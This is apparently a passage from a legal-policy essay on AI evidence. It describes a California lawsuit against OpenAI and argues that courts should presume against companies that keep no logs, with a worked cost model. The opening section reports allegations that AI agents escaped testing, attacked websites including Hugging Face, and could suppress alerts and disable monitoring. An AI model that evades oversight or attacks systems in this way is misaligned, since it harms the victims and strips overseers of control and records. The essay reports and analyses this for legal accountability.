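California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The dispute is partly about evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its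 agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The company allegedly answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The opening pages of the complaint present this as withholding, along with poor monitoring. They do not accuse OpenAI of destroying logs or failing to make them. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI holds many records that a judge could order it to release.

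According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of never building the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) says Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents disabled a monitor that was also the only recorder, there would be no record of what happened while it was off.

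OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and was sharing information with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a long report on one incident and still refuse to list the others.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts may count violations differently and reach much larger sums. The state also wants orders that would change how OpenAI operates, and these could matter far more.

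### The argument for shifting the burden of proof

Rules that list required records will always lag behind new products. A more general solution would make the company bear the cost of a missing record, even if no statute required it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The companies that design and run an AI system choose which records it will make, and the victim has no say.
2. They could have made the important records at a reasonable cost.
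3. Without those records, people with good claims often cannot prove them.
4. If the victim still has to prove everything, a company can benefit from a gap it created.
5. The company can avoid a presumption against it by keeping the record, or rebut it with other evidence.
6. Courts should therefore presume, against the company, the facts that a reasonable record would have settled.

The first premise is too simple when several companies share a system. The retailer chose not to include an approval field, but only the model's provider could have kept the raw reasoning. The provider may have deleted it because the retailer had asked for zero data retention. A fair rule would hold each company responsible for the records it controlled, as the AI Act's duties do. If one company asked another to delete something, the presumption should apply to the company that asked.

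Storage costs give little reason to doubt the second premise, at least for text, but privacy gives more. If companies fear that courts will presume against them whenever a record is missing, they may keep everything, and the people in those records will lose privacy. The drafters of Rule 37(e) worried about a similar reaction when they required intent. A court should not penalise a company for deleting data that privacy law required it to delete.

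After an accident, a lawyer can nearly always name one more log field that would have been useful. A company that recorded 50 sensible fields should not lose a case because it left out one that seems obvious only in hindsight. Courts would have to ask what a competent engineer would have recorded when the system was built, and a logging standard would make that question much easier to answer.

The third premise holds for only some facts. Maria can prove her loss from the bank statement, so a missing trace gives no reason to presume anything about where the money went. But the missing trace does make it harder for her to prove that nobody approved the payment. The Florida court's condition in *Valcin* suits this difference well, because the burden shifts only if the missing record prevents the claimant from making her case.

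The fourth premise is about fairness and incentives, and should not be confused with the idea that a missing record is a sign of guilt. Someone who destroys a document after a lawsuit begins has probably read it, so its destruction suggests that the contents were damaging. But an engineer who leaves a field out of a log two years before an accident knows nothing about that accident, so the missing field doesn't make it more likely that the company was at fault for it. Courts that shift the burden for missing logs should say that they do so to be fair to victims and to encourage better records.

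Companies have most reason to object to the fifth premise. A company can in principle rebut a presumption, but without a log it may have no evidence to do so. A small firm whose disk failed could lose a case it deserved to win. It might still have bank records, witnesses or reruns of the same model, and a court could excuse a loss that happened despite reasonable care. But without other evidence or an excuse, the presumption will in effect decide the case.

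The argument is strongest when a statute or an accepted standard specifies the record in advance, as in *Mt. Clemens*. The company then knows what it has to keep and for how long, and it can hardly complain that it is being judged in hindsight. If no statute or standard specifies the record, a presumption makes sense only for records that almost any engineer would expect an investigator to need, such as who approved a payment and which version of the model was running. Extending the presumption to any record that might have helped would make it too unpredictable.

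### When logging pays

Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year of a claim for 10 million dollars. Without logs, it would lose 20% of such cases, because most claimants could not prove what happened. With logs, it would lose 40%, and logging costs 5,000 dollars a year. Its expected annual cost is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 million = 20,000 dollars without logs and 0.01 × 0.4 × 10 million + 5,000 = 45,000 dollars with them. A company that cares only about minimizing this cost would therefore choose not to keep logs.

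Now suppose the courts presume a defect when the logs are missing, so that a company without them loses 70% of cases.

| Rule | Expected cost without logs | Expected cost with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove everything | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Missing logs create a presumption | $70,000 | $45,000 |

The company now saves 25,000 dollars a year by logging. A weaker presumption would also change the company's decision if it expected to lose more than 45% of cases without logs.

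Making logs cheaper would not have the same effect. Even if logs were free, the company would expect to pay 40,000 dollars with them and 20,000 without them. In this example, most of the cost of logging comes from claims that succeed because the evidence exists.

Logs can also help the company prevent accidents, but under the ordinary burden of proof, they would save it money overall only if they helped it cut the yearly chance of a claim from 1% to below 0.375%.

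A fine for failing to log could replace the presumption, but it would have to add more than 25,000 dollars to the expected cost of not logging. If inspectors caught one offender in twenty each year, the fine would have to exceed 500,000 dollars. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, so the maximum is large enough. Finding offenders is harder than setting a large enough fine. A presumption doesn't require inspectors because injured people bring the cases, but it does nothing about harms that nobody notices.

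The presumption also puts less pressure on companies that are unlikely to hurt anyone. With the same figures, logging is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a claim is above about 1 in 600. A company that uses an agent to sort holiday photos could reasonably decide not to keep detailed logs. Companies that cannot pay large claims will be harder to influence. A start-up with only 100,000 dollars can lose no more than that through the presumption in a 10 million dollar case, so it may prefer to take the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer that has to pay the claim would probably insist on logs.

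The presumption also does harm when companies still fail to keep logs. Suppose courts always decide correctly when they have logs, so the company is in fact responsible in 40 of every 100 cases. Without logs or a presumption, it loses 20, and at least 20 people with good claims get nothing. With the presumption it loses 70, so it pays in at least 30 cases where it did nothing wrong. If the company still kept no logs, the courts would make more mistakes than they did without the presumption. The presumption is justified only if it leads most companies to keep the records.

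A company could also respond to the presumption by keeping the wrong records. It might log every tool call and each employee's login, but leave out the text the agent retrieved because that is the most likely to be embarrassing. If any log were enough to escape the presumption, this partial one would protect the company. Courts would therefore have to apply the presumption to each missing fact separately, so that a retailer with a perfect record of its payments would still have to prove that somebody approved them.
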